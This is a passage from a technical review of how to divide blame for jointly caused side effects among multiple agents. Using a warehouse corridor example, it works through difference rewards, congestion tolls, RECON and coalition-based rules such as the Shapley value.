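Splitting the penalty equally can also stop a team from finding the right combination of different actions. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots carrying one large load past an obstacle. One robot needs to push sideways while the other two keep moving towards the goal. If the load hits the obstacle and all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and the load gets stuck.

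SafeDiSTL trains the robots together and weights each robot's cost by its sensitivity, which is how much a small change in its action would have changed the worst violation in the whole run, including delayed effects. It charges only for increases in the maximum violation. If the load overlaps the obstacle by 2 cm, then 5 cm, then 3 cm, the costs are 2, 3 and 0, which add up to the worst overlap. Suppose the sensitivities at the second step give the three robots weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their charges are then 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which average to that step's cost of 3.

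SafeDiSTL also reverses the priorities of the side-effects papers. It limits the expected harm and looks for the best task performance within that limit, which suits harms too serious to rank below the task. During training, the weight on harm rises when the harm exceeds the limit and falls when the harm is below it.

In simulations with one obstacle, robots using SafeDiSTL delivered the load without touching the obstacle in 35.6 per cent of runs. A method that gave every robot the same shared penalty succeeded in 7.0 per cent, and one that ignored the penalty succeeded in 8.8 per cent. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL succeeded in only 3.5 per cent of runs, so hard versions of the task remain mostly unsolved.

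A traffic experiment is closer to the corridor. Six outer regions control how many vehicles they send into a shared centre, where traffic slows down when there are too many vehicles. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4 per cent as many trips as a method with no crowding constraint, and spent only 0.3 per cent as much time over the crowding limit. Two other constrained methods reduced crowding to the same level but completed only 47.6 and 42.5 per cent as many trips as the unconstrained method.

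These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of unequal shares, because SafeDiSTL also measures the penalty differently from the other methods. Its weights reflect how strongly an action affects the harm, but not whether the action increases or reduces it, so a robot pushing the load away from the obstacle can receive as large a share of the penalty as one pushing towards it. Zheng and colleagues leave direction to future work. The method also needs derivatives of the robots' motion, which are hard to obtain when there is a lot of physical contact.

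### One considerate agent

Another way to avoid dividing the penalty is to make one agent care about everyone else. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' expected returns to a learning agent's own reward. An expected return is the total reward that an agent can expect from a given state onwards. When the learner finishes its task in state $s'$, its reward for the last step is

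$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the learner's own reward, and each $V$ is a possible measure of how good a state is for whoever acts next. Because the correct $V$ is unknown, the learner weights each one by its probability $P(V)$. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weights on its own reward and on the others' prospects. One variant replaces the average over $V$ with the worst case, and another counts losses to the others without giving credit for improvements.

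In one kitchen test, the learner's cooking left traces of peanut, and the next cook was allergic to peanuts. A learner that modeled the next cook as itself took one extra step to clean up, but the kitchen was still unusable for that cook. The considerate learner took two steps to disinfect the kitchen, so the next cook could start without delay.

An earlier version of the paper, by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), also covers agents that act at the same time. In one example, a learner and an agent with a fixed policy need the same key to make a box. A learner with $\alpha_2 = 0$ scores $-24$ and leaves with the key, so the other agent scores $-123$. Returning the key lowers the learner's score by 1 point and raises the other agent's by 90, so the learner returns it once $\alpha_2$ exceeds $1/90$. Above $\alpha_2 = 1$, the learner lets the other agent use the key first, which lowers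 the learner's score by another 8 points and raises the other agent's by another 8.

The other agents keep fixed policies in both versions. Alamdari and colleagues chose this because a robot often cannot make the people around it cooperate. But for a joint side effect, it means the learner can remove only the harm it could prevent alone.

Suppose A is the considerate robot and gives full weight to the people who need the corridor. A loses 2 points by going round. In case one, its detour removes a penalty of 10, so A takes it, even if B would lose fewer points by going round, because B's policy is fixed. In case two, even if A goes round, B and C are still in the corridor with large shelves, so the penalty stays at 10. A would lose 2 points and help nobody, so it goes in. If B and C would also lose 2 points each by going round, any two of the robots could remove the penalty for a combined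 loss of 4 points, but no robot gains by being the first to go round.

Making all three robots considerate does not solve this if each treats the others' current policies as fixed. In case two, each robot calculates that its own detour would achieve nothing, so all three stay. In case one, A and B may both leave when only one needs to. Choudhury and colleagues make the related objection that methods of this kind leave one agent responsible for everyone's interests.

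### Whether coordination can scale

Rustagi and Saisubramanian reject coordinated Q-learning for large teams because distributed constraint optimisation is intractable for large problems. This objection is fair for the general problem, but the difficulty depends on which robots interact as well as how many there are.

*Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) uses variable elimination, an exact method that removes agents from the problem one at a time. The computation required grows exponentially with the graph's induced width, which is roughly the largest number of remaining agents linked to any agent when it is removed. For ten robots in a row with 5 actions each, the width is 1, so the largest table has 25 entries. Joining the ends of the row into a ring raises the width to 2 and the table to 125 entries. If every robot interacts with every other, the width is 9 and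 the table has an entry for each of the 9,765,625 joint actions.

Message passing works better when there are many links. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) uses Max-Plus, a close relative of Max-Sum whose running time grows linearly with the number of links. If 100 robots all interact in pairs, there are 4,950 links, and a round of messages takes about 250,000 comparisons, which is easy for a computer. But such a graph has many loops, which can make the messages grow without limit. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) describes two partial remedies, subtracting the average from each message and keeping the best joint action found so far. The robots then always have an answer when time runs out, though it may not be the best one.

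Choudhury and colleagues' experiments do little to settle the dispute. They use at most seven robots, and every interaction graph is a tree, the shape for which Max-Sum is exact. This includes the graphs they call "dense", in which one robot can have three neighbours instead of two. If the model represents robots as pairs, just three robots form a loop when any two of them can block a corridor together.

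Large groups of robots that jointly incur a penalty are a harder obstacle than large teams. A flat penalty for ten robots in one corridor needs a single term for all ten, as it did for three, and neither a sparse graph nor faster messages will split that term. Counting agents may help, because the corridor penalty depends only on the number of large shelves. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 method for large populations in which Ling and colleagues track how many agents are in each local state, but not which ones. Ten robots that are each in or out of the corridor have 1,024 combinations but only 11 possible counts.

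Communicating during the work also takes computing power and bandwidth. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) describes message passing for every action as impractical in most applications where both are limited, and proposes learning a sparser graph. Warehouse robots on a reliable wireless network may be able to communicate this often, but underwater robots collecting samples near coral would find it much harder. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still lists scalable coordination among the open problems for agents that share safety constraints.

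With a local penalty, the robots can act without these messages.

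## Blame from changing one agent at a time

One way to set a robot's local penalty is to change that robot, hold the others fixed, and measure how much the joint penalty changes. This requires one comparison for each robot, rather than one for every combination of robots.

### The difference reward

The difference reward compares the joint outcome with an agent to the outcome without it. For a joint penalty, the charge to robot $i$ is

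$$D_i(s) = R_N(s) - R_N(s_{-i}, c_i).$$

Here $s_{-i}$ lists the other robots' states, and $c_i$ is a default state for robot $i$, such as being outside the corridor. If A and B block the corridor and the penalty would be 0 without A, then A's charge is 10.

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, use a more general version that they call the wonderful life utility. They studied routers that send data packets across a network. A router that picks the cheapest path for its own packets ignores the cost it adds to other routers' packets, which Wolpert and Tumer also call a side effect. They define

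$$WLU_\sigma(\zeta) = G(\zeta) - G(CL_\sigma(\zeta)).$$

$G$ scores $\zeta$, the whole history of all the agents' states. The operation $CL_\sigma$ "clamps" one part of that history, $\sigma$, to a fixed value, which is zero in the paper. Subtracting the clamped history's score from the original score gives roughly the value that would be missing if the agent had never existed, which is why the name refers to Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*. There is no need to simulate how the other agents would have behaved without it, because clamping only edits the recorded history before the score is recalculated, even if the edited history could never have happened.

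The wonderful life utility clamps the agent's effect set, which is everything in the history that would change if the agent's own state changed. In a data network this set can be large, because routing a packet one way adds to the load on every router downstream. In the corridor problem, transition independence limits the set to the robot's own later states, so the wonderful life utility is the difference reward summed over the run.

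### Why a lower charge means less joint harm

Suppose A moves to a different local state while the others stay where they are, so the joint state changes from $s$ to $s'$. The default term in $D_A$ does not depend on where A is, so it cancels:

$$D_A(s') - D_A(s) = R_N(s') - R_N(s).$$

Agent A can reduce its blame only by reducing the joint penalty, and both fall by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored if each agent's score rises exactly when the joint score does. They use the same cancellation to prove that the wonderful life utility makes a system factored. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form of such a score, which is the joint score minus any term that the agent's own move cannot affect.

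The choice of default therefore does not affect A's best move. Suppose B is in the corridor with a large shelf. If A's default is to be absent, A's penalty is 10 for going in and 0 for staying out. If the default is to be in the corridor with a large shelf, the penalty is 0 for going in and -10 for staying out. Going in is 10 worse than staying out in both cases. But the second default is useless for assigning blame, because it gives A no blame for a blocked corridor.

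Giving every robot the full joint penalty would also make the system factored. But in a large warehouse, A's penalty would then change with blockages at the far end of the building, and a robot learning from experience would struggle to pick out the effect of its own moves. Subtracting the default term removes much of this noise. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* adds that a shared score often requires centralised communication.

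The cancellation assumes that only one robot moves. Suppose A and B block the north corridor while the south one is empty. Each robot calculates that moving south would cut its blame from 10 to 0. If they replan at the same time, both go south and block that corridor instead, and both may go back in the next round.

The joint plan with the least harm is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve its own score by changing its plan alone. But a factored system can also get stuck in a worse equilibrium, such as all three robots staying in the corridor in case two.

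### The same rule as a congestion toll

Economists and traffic engineers use the same calculation to price roads. If $v$ vehicles use a road and each trip takes $c(v)$, the total travel time is $v\,c(v)$. Taking one vehicle off the road reduces the total by

$$v\,c(v) - (v-1)\,c(v-1) = c(v) + (v-1)\,[\,c(v) - c(v-1)\,].$$

The first term on the right is the driver's own travel time. The second is the delay the driver causes everyone else, which a marginal-cost toll charges to the driver. For heavy traffic, where one vehicle makes little difference, the standard formula replaces the second term with $v\,\frac{dc}{dv}$. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) uses this version as the reward for a program that assigns routes.

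Wolpert and Tumer describe a road network in which such a toll would help. Six travellers can each take either of two routes. Each route has one road that costs $10x$ when $x$ travellers use it and another that costs $50+x$. With three travellers on each route, each traveller's total cost is 83. A new link then opens that costs $10+x$ to use and lets a traveller take both of the $10x$ roads and neither of the others. If everyone minimises their own cost, two travellers take each of the three possible paths, and each traveller's total cost rises to 92. This is Braess's paradox, where adding a road makes everybody worse off.

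The calculation below applies their costs to one traveller deciding whether to switch while the other five stay on the old routes.

| | Own cost | Cost added for the other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the old route | 83 | 22 | 105 |
| Take the new link | 81 | 50 | 131 |

Without a toll, the traveller switches to the link to save 2. With a toll equal to the cost that switching adds for the others, switching costs 26 more than staying, so nobody uses the link and everyone's cost stays at 83.

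In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations, routers that used a rough estimate of their effect sets and learned the costs from experience almost always avoided the paradox. Routers that sent packets along the lowest-cost path had costs up to 32 per cent higher, even though they had more information.

A traffic experiment gives a more mixed picture. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt. Human drivers first settled into their routes, and then autonomous vehicles that learned from experience replaced 40 per cent of them. For each autonomous vehicle, the simulator ran the day again without it, with everyone else's route and departure time unchanged. The vehicle's reward was

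$$r_i = -e_i - \beta\,m_i,$$

where $e_i$ is its own travel time, $m_i$ is the total delay it caused the others and $\beta$ is the weight on that delay. When $\beta = 1$, this is exactly the difference reward for total travel time.

With $\beta = 0$, human drivers' trips took 1.66 per cent longer than before the autonomous vehicles arrived. With $\beta = 0.1$, the increase was 1.06 per cent. Psarou and colleagues also report that the autonomous vehicles did better, but by only 0.05 percentage points, while results varied by about 0.7 points between runs.

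Larger weights increased total travel time, at $\beta = 0.5$ in Ingolstadt and at $\beta = 1$ in the second network, Provins. The Provins result is unexpected in theory, because $\beta = 1$ is the weight at which each vehicle's reward matches the effect on the total. One possible reason is that hundreds of vehicles were learning at once, while the guarantee covers one vehicle changing alone. Each $m_i$ is also a sum of small changes across about a thousand trips, so it may be too noisy to learn from. Psarou and colleagues did not test either explanation.

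The reruns also take a lot of computation. About 414 autonomous vehicles training for 10,000 simulated days need 4.14 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried charging only the vehicles whose route choices had the largest estimated effect on total travel time. Charging the top 40 per cent kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers and required about 2.46 million extra runs, including 800,000 to identify those vehicles. But charging only a few agents can put most of the burden of good behaviour on them. When Psarou and colleagues charged only the top 10 per cent, those vehicles' trips became 0.18 per cent longer than before, while the other autonomous vehicles' trips became 4.21 per cent shorter.

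### Removing robots from the corridor

The warehouse has a formula for the harm, so removing a robot takes a subtraction and not a simulation. With the joint penalty of 10 for two or more large shelves, the charges are:

| | A | B | C | Sum of charges | Joint penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one (A and B carry large shelves) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Case two (all three carry large shelves) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

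In case one, A and B each receive blame for the whole blockage, so the total blame is twice the harm. In case two, no agent receives any blame.

Both results follow from the shape of the penalty. Let $f(N)$ be the penalty for $N$ large shelves in the corridor. Removal charges each of those robots only for the last step, $f(N) - f(N-1)$, so the charges add up to

$$N\,[\,f(N) - f(N-1)\,].$$

The penalty itself is the sum of all $N$ steps from an empty corridor. If each additional robot does more harm than the one before, the last step is the largest and the charges add up to more than the harm. If each does less, they add up to less. The threshold penalty does both, because it jumps from 0 to 10 at the second robot and then stays flat. Here are the results for three large shelves under several penalties:

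| Penalty | $f(2)$ | $f(3)$ | Charge to each robot | Sum of charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for each robot | 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 for each pair | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| $10\ln(N+1)$ | 11.0 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Threshold of two | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The charges match the harm only in the first row, where there is no joint effect to divide. In the third row, the penalty grows logarithmically, as it does in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's experiments. With ten robots, the penalty is 24.0 and the charges total 9.5. The penalty keeps growing as more robots are added, but the charges never total more than 10.

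Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found the same two weaknesses in a related rule they call marginal contribution. Under this rule, an agent's blame is how much the team's expected return would rise if that agent, instead of being removed, switched to its best policy while the others kept theirs. The total blame can exceed what the team could gain even if every agent changed its policy. When improvement requires coordination, the rule may assign very little blame.

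Penalties that add up to too much are often acceptable in planning, because doubling every penalty doesn't change the choices of a robot that has already pruned its actions. Double counting matters more when a robot weighs the penalty directly against its task, or when a manager reads the number as a share of responsibility. Wolpert and Tumer also point out that agents can fall into a tragedy of the commons even when their scores add up to the joint score, so a correct total is not enough to make them work together.

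The zero charges in case two are a worse problem for planning. Each robot's local penalty for entering the corridor is zero, so all three enter it again.

### How RECON changes the comparison

Rustagi and Saisubramanian designed their blame rule, RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), for joint side effects. They object that existing methods vary all the features of a state, including ones unrelated to the harm. In their corridor example, moving a robot elsewhere does not show how much its large shelf contributed to the harm.

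A comparison that moves an agent can hide its contribution to a side effect. Suppose A is helping to block the north corridor, and the comparison places it in the south corridor next to another large shelf. The north corridor clears but the south one becomes blocked, so the joint penalty stays the same and A appears blameless. Changing only A's shelf and leaving A where it is avoids this mistake.

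RECON therefore uses counterfactual neighbours, which are joint states that differ from the current one only in the dynamic global features. For each robot, it narrows these down twice:

- It keeps only the neighbours that differ in features the robot itself controls, such as its own shelf. Everybody else's shelves stay the same.
- It keeps only the neighbours that the system can reach from its starting state. Rustagi and Saisubramanian call these valid.

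The second condition rules out impossible alternatives. Each warehouse robot has an assigned shelf, so a robot with a large shelf may never be able to carry a small one. But it can pass through the corridor with no shelf on its way to collect its load. In the corridor example, the numbers are the same whether the alternative is a small shelf or no shelf.

Let $s_c^{i,v}$ be the set of valid neighbours for robot $i$. RECON first calculates an intermediate value:

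$$b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(R_N^* + \epsilon + \big(R_N(s) - \min_{s' \in s_c^{i,v}} R_N(s')\big)\Big).$$

The inner difference is the current penalty minus the lowest penalty the robot could have achieved by changing its own features. $R_N^*$ is the largest possible joint penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

The inner difference can be negative if every alternative would have been worse. It ranges from $-R_N^*$ to $R_N^*$, so adding $R_N^*$ and halving the result rescales it to lie between 0 and $R_N^*$. The small constant keeps the value above zero. RECON then normalises these values so that the robots' shares add up to the joint penalty:

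$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_{j} b_j(s)}\,R_N(s).$$

The table applies Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula to the three-robot example, with $R_N^* = 10$ and $\epsilon$ small enough to ignore. They do not work through this example themselves.

| | Current penalty | Lowest penalty the robot could achieve | $b_i$ | Share $B_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Case one: B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
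| Case one: C | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Case two: each robot | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.33 |

In case one, for example, the values of $b_i$ add up to 25, so A's share is $10/25 \times 10 = 4$. The shares add up to 10 in both cases, so case two no longer leaves every agent without blame.

### Why the harmless robot pays

In case two, all three inner differences are 0, so without the constants the rule would divide zero by zero. With $R_N^*$ in the formula, every robot gets the same positive value, and the rule splits the penalty equally.

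But the same constant gives the harmless C half as much blame as A in case one. This breaks a condition that Triantafyllou and colleagues call invariance: an agent should get no blame if adding it to a group never increases what that group could gain by changing its behaviour. Plain removal correctly gives C no blame here.

Half is also the lowest ratio the formula allows between a harmless robot's share of the penalty and that of the most heavily blamed robot. A robot whose changes make no difference has $b_i = R_N^*/2$, leaving out $\epsilon$, and no robot can have more than $R_N^*$. The ratio gets closer to one when $R_N^*$ is large compared with the harm being penalized. If some unrelated harm elsewhere in the building could reach a penalty of 100, A's share of the corridor penalty would be 3.44 and C's 3.13, almost an equal split.

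Large teams make this worse, because the sum in the denominator runs over every robot in the system, including those nowhere near the corridor. Suppose A and B block the corridor and all the other robots are harmless, with $R_N^* = 10$ again:

| Robots in the team | Share of A or B | Share of each harmless robot | Total charged to harmless robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 6.7 |
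| 25 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 8.5 |

With 25 robots, a team size that Rustagi and Saisubramanian used in their experiments, the harmless ones would receive 85 per cent of the penalty. Ranking the robots by blame would still put A and B at the top, but the shares are much less useful for measuring how much harm each robot did.

A simple fix would be to drop the constant whenever at least one robot has a positive inner difference. Case one would then give 5, 5 and 0. Case two would still need the equal split, which has its own problem when a harmless robot is present.

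### From joint states to local penalties

RECON calculates $B_i(s)$ for a joint state, but a robot that plans alone needs a penalty for its own local state $\hat s_i$. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's algorithm fills this gap with one line:

$$R_N^i(\hat s_i) \leftarrow B_i(s), \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every joint state } s.$$

The same local state belongs to many joint states. When A is in the corridor with a large shelf, its share is 4 in case one, 3.33 in case two and 0 if no other large shelf is there. The paper does not explain how to combine these into one number. If the arrow is read literally, each new value replaces the old one, so the stored penalty would depend on which joint state the program processed last.

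The choice can change A's route. Suppose only A and B are in the warehouse, and both carry large shelves. The penalty is 10 for blocking the north corridor and 20 for blocking the south one, so A's share is 5 in the north and 10 in the south. B is in the north corridor 30 per cent of the time and in the south one 5 per cent.

| Rule for combining A's shares | North | South | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
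| Highest value | 5 | 10 | North |
| Average, weighted by how often B is there | 1.5 | 0.5 | South |
| Last value, if B happens to be elsewhere | 0 | 0 | Either |

The weighted average is the natural choice if A wants to minimise its expected charge, but it goes out of date when B replans.

The method of combining penalties also determines whether C's undeserved share does harm. If A and B block the corridor 30 per cent of the time regardless of where C is, C's weighted average is 0.6 in every location, because it receives a penalty of 2 whenever they block it, even if C is on the other side of the building. This uniform penalty gives C no reason to avoid any location. But if the program uses only joint states that occur under the current plans, and C always crosses the corridor at the same time as A and B, C's stored penalty is 2 for the corridor and 0 for places it visits at other times,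 which gives it a reason to make a pointless detour.

The published algorithm loops over all joint states, and 100 robots with 100 local states each have $10^{200}$ joint states. Yet Rustagi and Saisubramanian report solving warehouse problems with 100 robots in about 12 minutes. Their program presumably loops over only a small subset of the joint states, perhaps those that the robots' first plans reach.

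A could no longer plan alone if its local state recorded every shelf in the building, for the same reason as with the shared wear counter. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's general definition of the local state does include the dynamic global features, which one could argue should resolve the question, but in the warehouse experiments a robot's state describes only its own position, shelf and progress, and whether there is a corridor at its location.

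Another version of RECON trains a model to predict local penalties from a few features, such as shelf size and the presence of a corridor. If the training data included a separate example for each joint state, a model that minimised squared error would tend towards the average penalty. If the program stored a single value for each local state before training, the model's predictions would depend on the rule that produced that value.

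Reading the code would settle the question, but none seems to be available. Rustagi and Saisubramanian presented the method at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025, and in the latest version of the paper they promise to release code after acceptance. The text of their project page doesn't mention code, and their poster lists only a step that computes each agent's penalty function from the blame.

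### When single changes reveal nothing

In a variant of case two, a fourth robot, D, carries a small shelf through the corridor alongside the three robots carrying large ones. Changing any one robot's shelf leaves at least two large shelves in place, so the penalty stays at 10. RECON assigns each of the four robots a blame of 2.5, and plain removal assigns each a blame of zero.

Adjusting the constant cannot fix this. Changing D alone has the same effect as changing A alone, so a rule based only on single changes cannot distinguish between them. The difference appears when two robots change together. The corridor clears if A and B both switch to small shelves, but it stays blocked if A and D do.

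## Blame from considering every group of agents

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare what different groups of agents could have achieved. They treat any subset of the agents as a coalition, whose members could change their behaviour together while the other agents behave as before. A rule based on every coalition can distinguish the harmless D from the robots carrying large shelves.

### What a coalition could have prevented

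Let $\pi^b$ be the policies the agents actually follow, and let $J(\pi)$ be the team's expected return under the policies $\pi$. The inefficiency of a coalition $S$ is the improvement it could make by switching to its best joint policy while the other agents keep theirs:

$$\Delta_S = \max_{\pi_S} J(\pi_S, \pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b).$$

$\Delta$ without a subscript is the improvement all the agents can achieve together. A larger coalition can always achieve at least as much improvement as any smaller coalition it contains, because the extra members can keep their old policies.

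In general, $J$ has to include the robots' tasks as well as the harm. If it counted only the harm, any robot could clear the corridor by never leaving its dock. But when $J$ includes the tasks, $\Delta_S$ also includes losses unrelated to the harm, such as those from a delivery by a slow route. The corridor example avoids both problems by leaving the tasks out and allowing only one change, from a large shelf to a small one. $\Delta_S$ is then the amount by which the coalition could have lowered the joint penalty.

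| Coalition | Case one (A and B carry large shelves) | Case two (all three do) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 10 | 10 |
| B and C | 10 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 10 |

Removal uses only the first three rows, which is why it finds nobody to blame in case two.

### Four ways to turn these values into shares

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Imagine that the robots change their shelves one at a time in a random order, and that each is charged for the improvement at the moment it changes. Its Shapley value is its average charge over all the orders:

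$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(\Delta_{S \cup \{i\}} - \Delta_S\big).$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ change before agent $i$. In case one, the corridor clears as soon as either A or B changes. Each changes before the other in half of the orders, so the shares are 5, 5 and 0. In case two, the corridor clears when the second robot changes. Each robot is second in a third of the orders, so each share is 3.33.

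The Banzhaf index averages the same differences but gives every coalition equal weight (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026, *Dimensions of Power*). In case two, A can join nobody, B, C or both, and the improvements are 0, 10, 10 and 0, which average 5. B and C also average 5, so the three shares add up to 15, more than the penalty of 10.

Max-efficient rationality hands out as much blame as it can without charging any coalition more than that coalition could have prevented:

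$$\max_\beta \sum_i \beta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i \le \Delta_S \ \text{ for every } S.$$

In case two, no robot alone could have prevented anything, so every robot's share of blame is zero. In case one, A's and B's shares add up to 10, but the rule does not determine the split. Assigning all 10 to A is as good a solution as assigning 5 to each, so the rule needs a way to break ties.

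Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced the fourth rule, average participation. They call an agent pivotal if it adds something to at least one coalition. The rule divides each coalition's inefficiency equally among its pivotal members, then averages each agent's shares over all $2^n - 1$ non-empty coalitions. In case two, A receives 0 from the coalition of A alone, 5 from each pair it belongs to and 3.33 from the full team. The total is 13.33, and dividing by the 7 coalitions gives 1.90.

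| Rule | Case one: A, B, C | Total | Case two: each robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Banzhaf index | 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Max-efficient rationality | A and B share 10, C has 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 4.29, 4.29, 0 | 8.57 | 1.90 | 5.71 |

All four rules assign no blame to C in case one, whereas RECON assigns it 2. The four rules also assign none to D, the fourth robot with a small shelf. The Shapley shares of the other three robots stay at 3.33 when D joins them. Under average participation, their shares drop from 1.90 to 1.78, although D has no effect on the harm.

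In case two, once the robots have pruned their actions, the amount of any positive blame makes no difference, so three of the rules would lead to the same plans. Only max-efficient rationality would send all the robots back in.

### Harm that is partly unavoidable

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to harms that depend on chance. In its example, two cars approach a junction in snow. If neither brakes, they crash. When braking, the first car fails to stop 20 per cent of the time and the second fails 60 per cent of the time. If both brake, the chance of a crash is $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$.

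Suppose neither brakes. The first car could have lowered the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.2, an improvement of 0.8. The second could have improved it by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. The Shapley shares are

$$\tfrac12(0.8) + \tfrac12(0.88 - 0.4) = 0.64 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(0.4) + \tfrac12(0.88-0.8) = 0.24.$$

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that even careful driving would have left, and nobody is blamed for it. Mu and Najib reverse the calculation by fixing a coalition's behaviour and letting everyone outside it do their best to prevent the harm. This gives the same Shapley shares.

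The first car gets more of the blame because it was better able to stop. This seems fair for a single incident, but it could reward neglecting maintenance. If the first car's brakes were as bad as the second's, its share would be 0.32 instead of 0.64. To avoid this, the model would have to treat maintenance as a choice that an agent could have made differently.

### What a good rule should do

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the rules by their formal properties. The table includes marginal contribution, their rule that charges each agent its own $\Delta_i$.

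| Property | Meaning | Shapley | Banzhaf | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to $\Delta$ | Yes | No | No | Weaker form | No |
| Validity | The shares never add up to more than $\Delta$ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rationality | No coalition pays more than it could have prevented | No | No | Yes | No | No |
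| Symmetry | Agents with the same effect on every coalition pay the same | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance | An agent that adds nothing to any coalition pays nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance monotonicity | An agent that improves the result, while the others stay the same, does not pay more | No | No | No | Weaker form | Yes |

For average participation, the weaker form of efficiency requires the total blame to equal the average inefficiency of all non-empty coalitions.

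The Shapley value breaks rationality, which one could object to. In case two it assigns A a blame of 3.33, although A could not have cleared the corridor alone. A rule that respects rationality has to assign no blame to any of the three robots, which leaves them no reason to change. Whether the blame is fair depends partly on whether the robots could coordinate, which none of these properties takes into account.

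### When an improvement raises the blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity at once. Their proof uses two agents with three actions each. The version below sets the proof in a corridor and multiplies its numbers by five.

Robots A and B block a corridor, and the penalty is 10. Either could clear the corridor completely by going round. Either could also park at the entrance, which leaves a narrow gap and sets the penalty at 5.5 whatever the other does.

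1. While both robots are in the corridor, each has the same power to clear it. By symmetry their shares are equal, and by efficiency they add up to 10. Each robot therefore has a share of 5.
2. A then parks at the entrance, and the penalty falls to 5.5.
3. B can no longer make any difference, so by invariance it has a share of 0.
4. By efficiency, A has to take the whole 5.5.

A has nearly halved the harm, and its blame has risen from 5 to 5.5. This breaks performance monotonicity.

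Suppose A uses these shares as penalties and doesn't have enough slack to go round. It has to choose between a penalty of 5 for staying in the corridor and 5.5 for parking at the entrance. It stays, and the harm remains at 10. If A had enough slack to go round, its blame would be zero and the problem would not arise.

Marginal contribution gives A the right incentive, since A's charge falls from 10 to 5.5, but it charges A and B 20 in total when both are in the corridor. Average participation is a compromise that lowers A's blame from 5 to 3.67 in this example. It guarantees a reduction only when the improvement leaves the same agents pivotal, and here B stops being pivotal. If parking at the entrance had lowered the penalty only to 9, average participation would have raised A's blame from 5 to 6, and the Shapley value would have raised it to 9.

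An experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues shows the same problem for an agent that is already doing its best. One agent steers an actor across an 8-by-8 grid and sometimes makes mistakes, such as entering a cell with a penalty of 0.5. A second agent can replace any move with the ideal one, for a penalty of 0.05. It decides when to intervene using an estimate of how often the first agent moves correctly.

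When the estimate is right, the second agent's interventions are the best response to the first agent's behaviour. Average participation and marginal contribution assign the second agent the least blame at exactly that point. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, do not. The formula for two agents suggests why:

$$\beta_2 = \tfrac12\,\Delta_2 + \tfrac12\,(\Delta - \Delta_1).$$

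The first part is zero when the second agent responds as well as it can. The second part is the loss that would remain if the first agent adopted its best policy and the second kept intervening. Most of these interventions would then be unnecessary, so the loss they cause adds to the second agent's blame, even though they prevented real mistakes. The second agent could lower this part of its blame by overestimating the first and intervening less.

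*On Blame Attribution* dealt with expected results, but the same group applied a similar condition to single events in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022).

### When several agents have to change

In another experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues varied how much coordination an improvement requires. Four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, move through a graph and choose the upper or lower level at every step. The team gains a point at a step if the agents on the lower level have enough total weight, and loses a point otherwise. All four always choose the upper level, so the team loses a point every time. The required weight is 1, 7, 9 or 10, so at least one, two, three or four agents, respectively, have to switch to the lower level for the team to gain a point.

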